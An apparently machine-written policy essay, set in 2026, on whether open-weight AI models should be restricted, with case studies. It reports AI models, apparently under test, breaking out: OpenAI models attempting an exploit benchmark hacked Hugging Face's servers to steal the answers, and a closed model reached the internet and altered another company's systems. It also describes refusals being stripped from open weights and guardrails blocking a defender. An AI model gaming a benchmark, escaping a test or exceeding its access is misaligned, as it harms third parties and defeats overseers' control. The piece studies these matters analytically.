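# Arguments for and against restricting open-weight AI models, and the comparison with driving licences and roadworthiness tests

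## What open-weight models are and what restricting them could mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Many of the best-known AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, instead stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and the public sends them requests. Companies including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have published weights for general-purpose models, and governments now have to decide whether such publication needs its own rules.

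Some people argue that sufficiently capable open-weight models will eventually need restrictions. Others argue that restrictions would do more damage to research, competition and security than they would prevent. A middle position is that the small models people run on personal computers should stay unrestricted, whatever happens to the largest ones. Road traffic is a familiar comparison, since states license drivers and inspect vehicles without banning cars. Whether the comparison holds depends a good deal on how open-weight models work.

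### Weights, and what people do with them

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on very large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model. The report puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished file costs very little.

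Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model to write medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a minority language that the developer ignored. Fine-tuning works equally well for purposes the developer would have refused to support.

Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. A developer can use it to acquire some of a rival's capability without having the rival's weights, so closed models are vulnerable too. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays New York Times reporting. The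 accusation is unproven, but if it is right, some of a closed model's abilities reached the public through an open-weight one.

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. An open-weight model that runs on the user's own computer is called a local model.

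Many open-weight models are too large to run on a personal computer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. According to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model uses only 16 of its 896 internal "experts" at a time. This reduces the computation for each word but not the size of the file. Most users of such a model will therefore access it through a company that owns or rents a data centre. A rule aimed at data centres could affect most K3 users but not people who run smaller models on their own laptops.

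### Open-weight, open-source and closed

Journalists and companies often call all of these models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software normally comes with everything needed to study and rebuild it, under a licence that places few conditions on the user. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models also do not usually count as open source because their licence terms are restrictive.

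Developers can give others different degrees of access to a model. A developer may keep the model entirely private, offer it through a chat application, let outside programmers send it requests by code, or let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers. The model is closed in all of these cases, because the weights stay under the developer's control. A developer can go further by publishing the weights alone, publishing the weights, data and code with limits on use, or publishing everything without limits.

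The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters a lot for science, because nobody can reproduce a training run without the data. It matters much less for misuse, because a downloaded model runs without its training data, and people can alter its behaviour starting from the weights. Proposals for restriction therefore focus on the weights.

### What changes at the moment of publication

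Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping people cause harm, and a closed model can have several layers of them. A filter can screen the request, the model can be trained to refuse certain tasks, and another filter can check the answer before the user sees it. Staff can also watch for patterns of abuse across accounts. When Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

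Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's controls over its use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, examine which of the usual controls depend on the developer standing between the user and the model. The developer cannot monitor what happens on somebody else's machine, and a user with the weights can leave out the filters on requests and answers. The developer also can no longer close an account, limit how often a person uses the model or reliably mark its outputs as AI-generated. The model's own training, including its trained refusals, remains. The assessment is notable because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes frontier weights itself, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety.

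Trained refusals are part of the weights, so anyone who can change the weights can remove the refusals. CBS News quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calling the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless", which slightly overstates the problem. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, a measure that resists later tampering much better than refusals do. But most users' lack of skill is weak protection because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one competent team can strip a model of its safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download. Fine-tuning a model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

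The operator of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Any product built on the old version also has the flaw.

A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the model, which deters casual misuse, but copies survive on private disks and other sites. Reuters' *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals* reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's closed Fable and Mythos models over security concerns about a month before Kimi K3 appeared. No government could do the same to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. This asymmetry is behind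 Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's scepticism about open-weight models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

A cautious developer therefore has to take precautions before publishing the weights. Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Staged release gives a developer time to find problems, but publishing the weights is still as irreversible as in any other release.

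Developers do not have complete control over closed models either. Customers can sometimes weaken a closed model's safeguards through developers' paid fine-tuning services, and thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Open weights also give users the control that developers give up. A clinic that runs an open-weight model on its own machines need not send patient records to anyone, and no company can alter or withdraw the model it relies on.

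### What "restriction" could mean

People who argue over "restricting open-weight AI" often have different measures in mind. These measures would apply to different parties and at different times, from before a model is trained to after harm has occurred.

- Limits on chips bind the makers and exporters of advanced processors, before a model exists. A developer that cannot obtain enough computing power cannot train a frontier model, whether it intends to publish the weights or not. The United States has tried to keep its best chips from China, and Key4biz's *Trump contro Kimi K3* treats the question of how Moonshot got so far as a neglected part of the debate.
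- Mandatory testing binds the developer before publication. The developer has to find out what the model can do and report it. For open weights a serious test would include versions that testers have deliberately altered for harm, since others may do the same later.
- A release licence also binds the developer before publication, but an authority takes the decision and can say no. In practice testing can shade into licensing. The White House has introduced a safety review of models before their release, which Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who now works for OpenAI, called a licensing regime in all but name, Key4biz reports.
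- Duties on hosting sites and cloud firms bind intermediaries from publication onwards. They might have to check who downloads a model, or refuse to carry versions that someone has modified for harm. US officials discussed an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted legal responsibility for failures, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, which relays a report by Axios.
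- A ban by country of origin binds companies, public agencies or individuals in the country that imposes it, usually after a foreign developer has published the model. It turns on who made the model. One version would put the developer on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, so that American firms would probably need a government licence to use its technology. Narrower versions cover only government purchasing, or single models.
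- A user licence binds the person who wants to run a model, before use. It is the direct counterpart of a driving licence. It does not figure among the options that Hindustan Times and The Decoder describe.
- Liability binds whoever the law holds responsible, and it takes effect after harm has occurred, though the prospect of paying may change behaviour earlier. Courts or legislators would have to choose between the original developer, the host and the person who altered the model. Bengio and colleagues regard this as unsettled, and so do Tse and colleagues.

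Each measure could apply to every published model or only to some. A law might set a compute threshold and cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It might instead set a capability threshold, based on what a model can do in tests. Many researchers would also consider marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A dangerous model could add little risk if an equally capable one is already available.

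Someone can therefore support one of these measures without supporting the others. A biosecurity specialist may want compulsory tests for every frontier model but see no reason to treat models differently based on where their developers are located. An official worried about hidden flaws in Chinese software may want an origin ban but have no objection to an American company publishing equally capable weights. OpenAI signed a July 2026 industry letter defending open weights while privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to New York Times reporting relayed in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Those two positions are logically compatible, whatever the commercial motive.

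In the comparison with cars, type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before anyone sells it, resembles a release licence based on tests. A driving licence corresponds to a user licence. The roadworthiness test, a recurring inspection of vehicles already in use, is harder to match to a restriction on models, because nobody can call in every downloaded copy for inspection.

### Kimi K3 and the dispute of July 2026

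Specialists had considered these questions for years. The questions became urgent in Washington in mid-July 2026, when Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba and Tencent, presented Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-weight model. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. On some tasks, K3 appeared to be much closer than that.

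Moonshot AI said that K3 performed worse overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed systems, but better than the other models in the company's tests. A developer's own benchmarks deserve some suspicion, but outside evaluators also rated K3 highly. In the testing firm Vals AI's overall ranking, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and lost only to Fable 5, Reuters reported, while Artificial Analysis judged it comparable to the slightly older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On cybersecurity, however, the field that most worried officials, K3 lagged well behind the leading Western models, according to The Decoder.

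Kimi K3's price made its release more disruptive. Mynavi News' *Fable 5 / GPT 5.6 Solに肉薄、2.8兆パラメータに到達した「Kimi K3」公開* (2026) lists standard charges of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that such models read and write. Reuters said Moonshot and its Chinese competitors were releasing increasingly powerful models at sharply lower cost. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that many companies already preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, and 36Kr's *Kimi K3正式开源，3万亿模型权重全球开放* (2026) reported on 28 July that they were available on Hugging Face.

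By then the argument over restrictions was public. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, Axios had reported that US officials were weighing measures against Chinese models, and K3 had helped supporters of tighter rules regain influence. The administration held back after protests from Silicon Valley. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of October, the administration had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List.

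## The case that open-weight models will eventually need restrictions

Many people expect models to become too dangerous to publish freely at some point, and they expect governments to step in when that happens. Hardly anyone in the dispute of July 2026, however, openly asked for a ban on open-weight models. Anton Leicht, a commentator whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #179 Part 2*, described the industry letter defending open weights as "pushback against an agenda that mostly doesn't exist".

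### The argument step by step

The case has five premises:

1. AI capabilities will keep rising, and some of them will let a few people cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack.
2. Publishing a model's weights removes most of the developer's safeguards.
3. Nobody can undo the publication.
4. A few malicious people among millions of users are enough to cause the harm.
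5. Restrictions would keep the capability away from enough of those people to matter.

If all five are true, restricting the most capable models would prevent some mass harm. Whether governments should restrict them also depends on what everyone else would lose.

People on both sides largely accept that safeguards can be lost and that publication cannot be reversed. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the industry letter that Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies also signed. The signatories acknowledge that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they deny that prohibition is the right response.

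*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon told a Chinese open-weight model, stripped of its guardrails, that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, which shows that its refusals were gone, but not that the instructions were correct or that Yoon could have followed them.

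The case is for eventual restrictions because it depends on the claim that capabilities are rising. Removing the safeguards from a model that isn't capable of much harm doesn't make it dangerous, so a person can accept the rest of the argument and still welcome today's releases. Even Mowshowitz, who considers open-weight frontier models unsafe and thinks nothing can fix this, accepts that someone who expects very powerful AI can consistently support open release up to some level of capability. He adds that the level at which release becomes dangerous has turned out to be higher than he expected.

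Dave Kasten, another commentator in Mowshowitz's collection, argues that the US national security establishment will never let every private individual pose the kind of threat that only states pose now. He thinks the only open question is whether and when open-weight models will make such threats possible. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, suspects that most people who discuss open weights don't expect AI to create grave biological risks of this kind, and says nobody knows whether they are right. Much of the policy dispute is therefore about how dangerous AI will become.

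Anyone who accepts the forecast has reason to think restrictions will be needed soon. After Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that open models trail closed ones, or Chinese models trail American ones, by perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. If that estimate is right, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will probably appear in a downloadable one within a year. Mowshowitz expects this to happen with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

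### An invented example of expected harm

A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that 10 million people use an open-weight model. In a given year, one in a million of them tries to kill people with its help, which makes ten attackers. The model raises each attacker's chance of success by one in a thousand, compared with the tools the attacker would have had anyway. A successful attack kills 100 people. The expected number of extra deaths is the product of the four inputs:

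10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 100 = 1 death a year.

| Change to the example | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Ten times as many users, with the same malicious share | 10 |
| Ten times the malicious share | 10 |
| An added chance of success of one in a hundred | 10 |
| A successful attack kills a million people | 10,000 |
| No added chance of success | 0 |

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Some inputs, however, can plausibly vary far more than others. A popular model might gain ten times as many users, but most of the newcomers would be ordinary people, and a determined attacker would have found the model anyway. The number of deaths in an attack can range from none in a failed poisoning to millions in a pandemic. The size of the harm therefore affects the result most, provided that the model gives attackers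 some real help. If it gives them none, perhaps because an equally capable model is already available, the expected extra harm is zero, however deadly the weapon.

Both of those inputs depend mainly on what the model can do. The case for restriction therefore depends on whether the forecast about capabilities is right, and the number of downloads is a poor measure of the danger.

An expected value can also mislead. In the version with a million deaths, the chance that any attacker succeeds because of the model is about 1 per cent a year. Most likely, no such attack will succeed for decades, so a long period without one would be poor evidence that the release was safe.

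### Who holds the view, and what they would do about it

After people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open weights, the company published a post by Dario Amodei on 27 July 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He considers open weights irrelevant to this danger, since the worst model might be one that a state trains in secret for its army and security services. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, acting against their makers' intentions. He thinks open-weight models may carry a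 higher risk of these harms, because they lose safeguards and their release cannot be reversed.

Amodei wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against industrial-scale distillation. These measures mainly address the rivalry between states. To deal with misuse, he wants mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He would use the tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the risk. He says the testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree because it too has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

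Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found Amodei's statement ambiguous about what would happen to a model that failed the required tests, given that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic to mean that developers should release such models only at a time and in a way that reduces the risks. On that reading, the test works as a release licence. It could also block the release of the most capable open-weight models altogether, because developers may be unable to pass if they can't stop strangers from removing the safeguards.

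MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, is more explicit. He calls a ban on open models a "terrible idea" but objects that the US government's voluntary safety review apparently leaves them out. He hopes Congress will make such a review permanent and mandatory, and thinks it should then cover open models. He also accepts that a review cannot be enforced unless the government bans the models that fail it.

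MacCarthy's argument also covers accidents. During a cybersecurity test, a testing firm's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to excuse the new version from the tests the old one needed merely because Meta plans to give it away. This is a strong point about accidents, since most people will run a published model roughly as the developer made it.

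MacCarthy's answer on deliberate misuse is weaker. Critics say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but the operator of a closed model can still notice the abuse and close the account. If officials tested an open-weight model only with its safeguards intact, they would learn little about what an attacker could do with it.

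Alexander accepts most of the premises but still opposes acting now. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he describes himself as neutral and says that open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run. He also thinks a great deal would be lost without them, because they are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. He compares people who have such an AI to free yeomen, and those who don't to corporate serfs.

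His reason for waiting is political. He argues that societies hate paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly once it has begun. Campaigners should therefore demand early action only against dangers that would give no usable warning, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal use of open-weight models would give warning, because hackers would cause billions of dollars in damage and the government would then ban open weights long before the internet collapsed.

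Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks. The median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero, and agents such as anthrax and ricin do not spread from person to person on a large scale. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He expects that an early attack with one or two victims, which he calls the "first foreshock", will be enough to make governments act.

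He acknowledges that the best objection is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the interval between a small improvement in AI and a huge one. He thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will draw enough attention. But publishing a model can't be undone, so waiting is riskier than it would be with most technologies. A ban after the first small attack would stop the next model but leave every earlier one in circulation, so waiting works only if those earlier models can't enable a larger attack.

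The two bloggers also draw different conclusions from the same recent event. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of the hosting site Hugging Face. Alexander lists this with the September 11 attacks and COVID-19 as a sign that people react once harm has arrived. Mowshowitz also expects smaller disasters to come first if the change is gradual, but he doubts that governments will act seriously until people get hurt. The response to the Hugging Face attack strengthened that doubt.

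### From danger to restriction

The first four premises show that open release could be dangerous, but not that a restriction would help. If every serious attacker could obtain an equivalent model anyway, a restriction would take models away from honest users without preventing any serious attacks.

Suppose, in the invented example, that a release licence keeps the model from six of the ten attackers. The licence could prevent more or less than 60 per cent of the harm. The six may be the people with the least skill and money, who were unlikely to succeed even with the model. If the model adds one chance in 3,000 of success for each of them and one in 500 for each of the other four, the average is still one in a thousand, but the licence removes only a fifth of the expected harm. Alternatively, a model may help novices more than experts, who could manage without it, and a licence that stops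 novices would then prevent much of the harm.

Now suppose that the licence costs each of the 10 million users $50 a year in higher prices and lost uses, or $500 million in total, and that society would pay $10 million to prevent one death. The licence has to prevent 50 expected deaths a year to justify its cost. If it removes a fifth of the harm, a successful attack would have to kill at least 25,000 people for the licence to be worthwhile. It would be far too expensive if an attack killed 100 people, but well worth its cost if one killed a million. A licence that isn't justified today could therefore be justified in a few years if models make deadlier attacks possible.

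Several critics doubt that real restrictions would stop many dangerous people for long. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, accepts the security concern in principle. It argues that restrictions hinder less capable attackers but do very little against anyone who can train a model or steal one, and concludes that closed weights may gain time without changing the long-term outcome. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes a similar point about the US export control on Anthropic's models. It says such controls provide "friction and time" but not safety.

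The value of the extra time depends on what defenders can do with it. Software companies can repair many vulnerabilities in a few months. Amodei worries that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a delay of a few months would achieve little by itself, and a restriction would have to last much longer to be useful. The argument from biology therefore supports a stricter and longer-lasting rule than the argument from hacking, and such a rule is harder to maintain.

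A rule that applied only in the United States would miss many of the most capable open-weight models, since Chinese companies publish them. MacCarthy answers that US law can reach the hosting sites and cloud firms through which most people would get these models, and that the two countries could cooperate on the rest. China may also limit releases for its own reasons. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports on draft rules that cover core technologies of very large models. The criteria include 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training computation and two trillion parameters, a size that Kimi K3 exceeds. The draft is open for comment until 15 November 2026, and its effect on published weights is uncertain. But it suggests that China, the main supplier of open-weight models, could impose restrictions before the United States agrees on any.

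Restricting open-weight models would also cause real losses, including some to security. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that Hugging Face first used a commercial closed model to respond to the July attack, but the model's guardrails blocked the work. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that a group of 179 start-ups told the Trump administration that cutting them off from foreign models would be a "tax on intelligence". These examples show that restricting every open-weight model would do far more harm than restricting only a few of the most capable ones, though they don't prove that the most dangerous future models should be public.

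Some proposals try to keep part of the benefit of open weights. Mowshowitz cites a suggestion by Neil Chowdhury that developers give selected researchers full access to a model's internals without posting the weights online. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* favours openness. It proposes that American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule in return for protection from antitrust law, which would let them cooperate on security. But each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

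### The charge of self-interest

Critics of the case for restriction often point to the commercial interests of those making it. Closed laboratories sell access to their models, and a free model of similar quality threatens that business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that the two companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of their open competitors. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump adviser, accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture", which Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explains as using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

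Circumstantial evidence supports the suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards, and more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to go public. Newcomer's *High stakes battle over China policy* reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI predicted Washington would not ban Chinese models but would create "large amounts of regulatory risk" for their users. Newcomer hints that he also wanted this outcome.

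Amodei replies that he opposes the measure that would most directly protect his company, a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that a ban would shield US laboratories from competition but do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also wants the mandatory tests to apply to Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz adds that safety rules of this kind impose extra costs only on the leading companies.

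The reply deals well with bans based on a model's origin, but less fully with the rest of Amodei's programme. Techdirt (2026) asks why he wants action against distillation if testing would catch a dangerous model however it was made. Amodei's stated reason is competition with an authoritarian state, so the measure was not mainly meant to prevent misuse. But it would also hold back Anthropic's cheaper rivals, and Mishcon de Reya observes that an argument about which state should have powerful AI is not a safety argument.

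Techdirt also warns that compulsory testing can turn into expensive box-ticking that only large companies can afford. Exempting less capable models largely answers this objection, and Mishcon de Reya calls that the right structure, but the exemption does not help a small company that wants to publish a very capable model. Because a serious test of open weights has to cover altered versions, the same rule would also burden open models more than closed ones. Whether that is unfair depends on whether open models really carry extra risk.

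Opponents of restrictions have commercial motives too. Nvidia, which organised the industry letter, sells the chips that run open-weight models, and cheap models increase demand for those chips. Almost everyone in the dispute has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't determine whether their premises are true. Self-interest matters most where the public has to take a company's word for something, such as the results of its private tests or the right place for a threshold. Mishcon de Reya concludes that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone.

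## The case against restricting open-weight models

The broadest statement of the case against restrictions is the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. Microsoft and 24 other organisations signed it at launch, including Nvidia, Meta, the French developer Mistral and the hosting site Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios. Willison (2026) reported 235 signatories on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. Microsoft later closed the list with more than 270 signatories, which did not include Anthropic.

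The signatories want the US government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They concede that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", and their objection to "premature" restrictions does not rule out later ones.

Replying for Anthropic three days later, Dario Amodei agreed that open weights widen access, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The two sides still disagree on whether the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks once a model is dangerous.

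### Competition and cost

The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it and at what price. If the licence allows it, any company with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete to sell the same product. Customers can switch hosts without rebuilding their systems around a different model. The signatories expect this competition to spread to chips, cloud services and applications. They also expect organisations to save money by using cheap specialised models for routine work and paying for frontier models only when a problem needs one.

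Open models already seem to put pressure on prices. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* cites an estimate that the best ones cost roughly a third as much per unit of capability as closed models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats", meaning rivals could easily take their customers.

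However, someone still has to pay to train open models. Meta can give models away because it earns its money from advertising, and Nvidia because it sells chips. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of open release, concedes that only a few rich firms may be able to afford frontier training, and that they may stop sharing the results or attach commercial conditions. According to NDTV, large companies have also reportedly reduced their use of open models because they will pay more for managed services and the best performance.

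A restriction would reduce competition more the further behind the frontier it kept open models. A free model a few months behind limits what a closed laboratory can charge, but one three years behind probably doesn't. A rule would therefore preserve most of the competition if it delayed a few releases by some months, but not if it kept open models permanently well behind.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares bans on Chinese models with the US tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, less choice and less innovation in the United States. The comparison is a fair warning about protectionism, but it has little bearing on a safety rule that treats American and Chinese models alike.

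### Concentration of power

If the most capable AI systems come to determine economic and military strength, whoever controls them will have great power over everyone else. Restrictions would leave those systems with a few firms and the governments that supervise them. In *The Future is for Everyone* (Meta, August 2026), Mark Zuckerberg proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that only extreme concentration can make AI safe. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026), which says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, agrees with him on this point.

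This argument is harder to dismiss than the one about prices because it rests on the same forecast as the case for restriction, that AI will become more capable. A malicious user could do more damage with more capable AI, but a monopoly on it would also be more dangerous. Concentration can also reinforce itself because, as Brookings warns, it raises the risk of regulatory capture.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the point more aggressively. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* quotes him comparing Amodei's warnings to an Ottoman ban on printing in Arabic script, which he says let a few people keep control of dogma. NDTV notes that historians dispute parts of that story. The comparison also assumes that AI models are no more dangerous than books, which is itself in dispute.

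The main reply is that a published model is of limited use to people who can't run it. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 depend on a data centre, and Nvidia makes most of the processors that run such models. Open weights therefore move some of the dependence from the developer to cloud firms and chipmakers. They also benefit organisations with more computing power more, since a government with a hundred thousand processors can run far more copies of a downloaded model than a university with eight.

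Opponents of restriction can answer that a university can at least rent the processors, and that several cloud firms in different countries can offer the same model, so no single company can cut off a customer it dislikes. This protects customers, but it spreads access much more evenly than power. It also depends on developers continuing to publish weights, which a government can't ensure just by declining to restrict them. Meta built its reputation on open models, but it kept its flagship Muse Spark closed in April 2026, then promised in August to release the weights.

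### Scrutiny and repair

The signatories point to open-source software, which thousands of programmers inspect and improve, as evidence that transparency can be safer than secrecy. Researchers who have a model's weights can run any test without the developer's permission and study how the model computes its answers. They can look for concealed faults, such as a tendency to put backdoors into the code it writes. Outsiders can usually test a closed model only by sending it requests, and the developer may change it before anyone can repeat the test.

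Researchers use this freedom heavily. NDTV's article on the industry split cites an August study in which open models featured in 44 per cent of the year's papers on a single model family. According to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025. These figures indicate a lot of experimentation, but they don't measure how much of it made the models safer.

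When someone reports a vulnerability in Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, its security team keeps the report private, prepares a fix and then tells site owners to upgrade. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by Drupal's founder on dri.es, gives this as an example of responsible openness. The team can't force anyone to install the fix, but site owners want it because the vulnerability puts their own sites at risk.

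Public scrutiny is a good remedy for faults that harm a model's users, because they will want to replace it, as a hospital would if its model leaked patient data. But scrutiny is a poor remedy for faults that let users harm others. If a model helps people build weapons, the people who want that help have every reason to keep the old version.

### The Hugging Face case

The best-known example in the security argument is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded data. This let the attacking system run its own code, collect credentials and move into several of the company's internal clusters. The company's security staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events.

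Hugging Face's staff first tried closed models, but these blocked the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The company said that they did in hours what would usually take days, and that none of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems.

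On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role in the attack on Hugging Face. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the system inferred the site might host the benchmark's solutions and broke in to steal them.

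This case shows that guardrails on closed models can obstruct a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that an open-weight model can be good enough to use instead. It also shows that closed models can cause serious accidents while still held by their developer, which is why Mishcon de Reya thinks it counts against a "walled garden" approach. But a single case can't show how often any of this happens, or whether openness favours defenders overall.

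The Hugging Face incident also supports weaker conclusions than some commentators have drawn from it. A rule that covered only models more capable than GLM-5.2 would still have allowed Hugging Face to use that model in its defence. A US ban on Chinese models might have prevented this, since the company is American. Sherman (2026) draws attention to this dependence on a Chinese model in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. David Sacks, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), argues that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle". That is an argument for loosening the guardrails on closed models, and closed developers could partly address it by vetting security teams in advance and giving them fewer restrictions. However, vetting would not keep an investigator's sensitive data on the investigator's own machines.

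Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models and signed the industry letter at launch, but its conclusion was restrained. It advised companies to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, and said the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Control over data and systems

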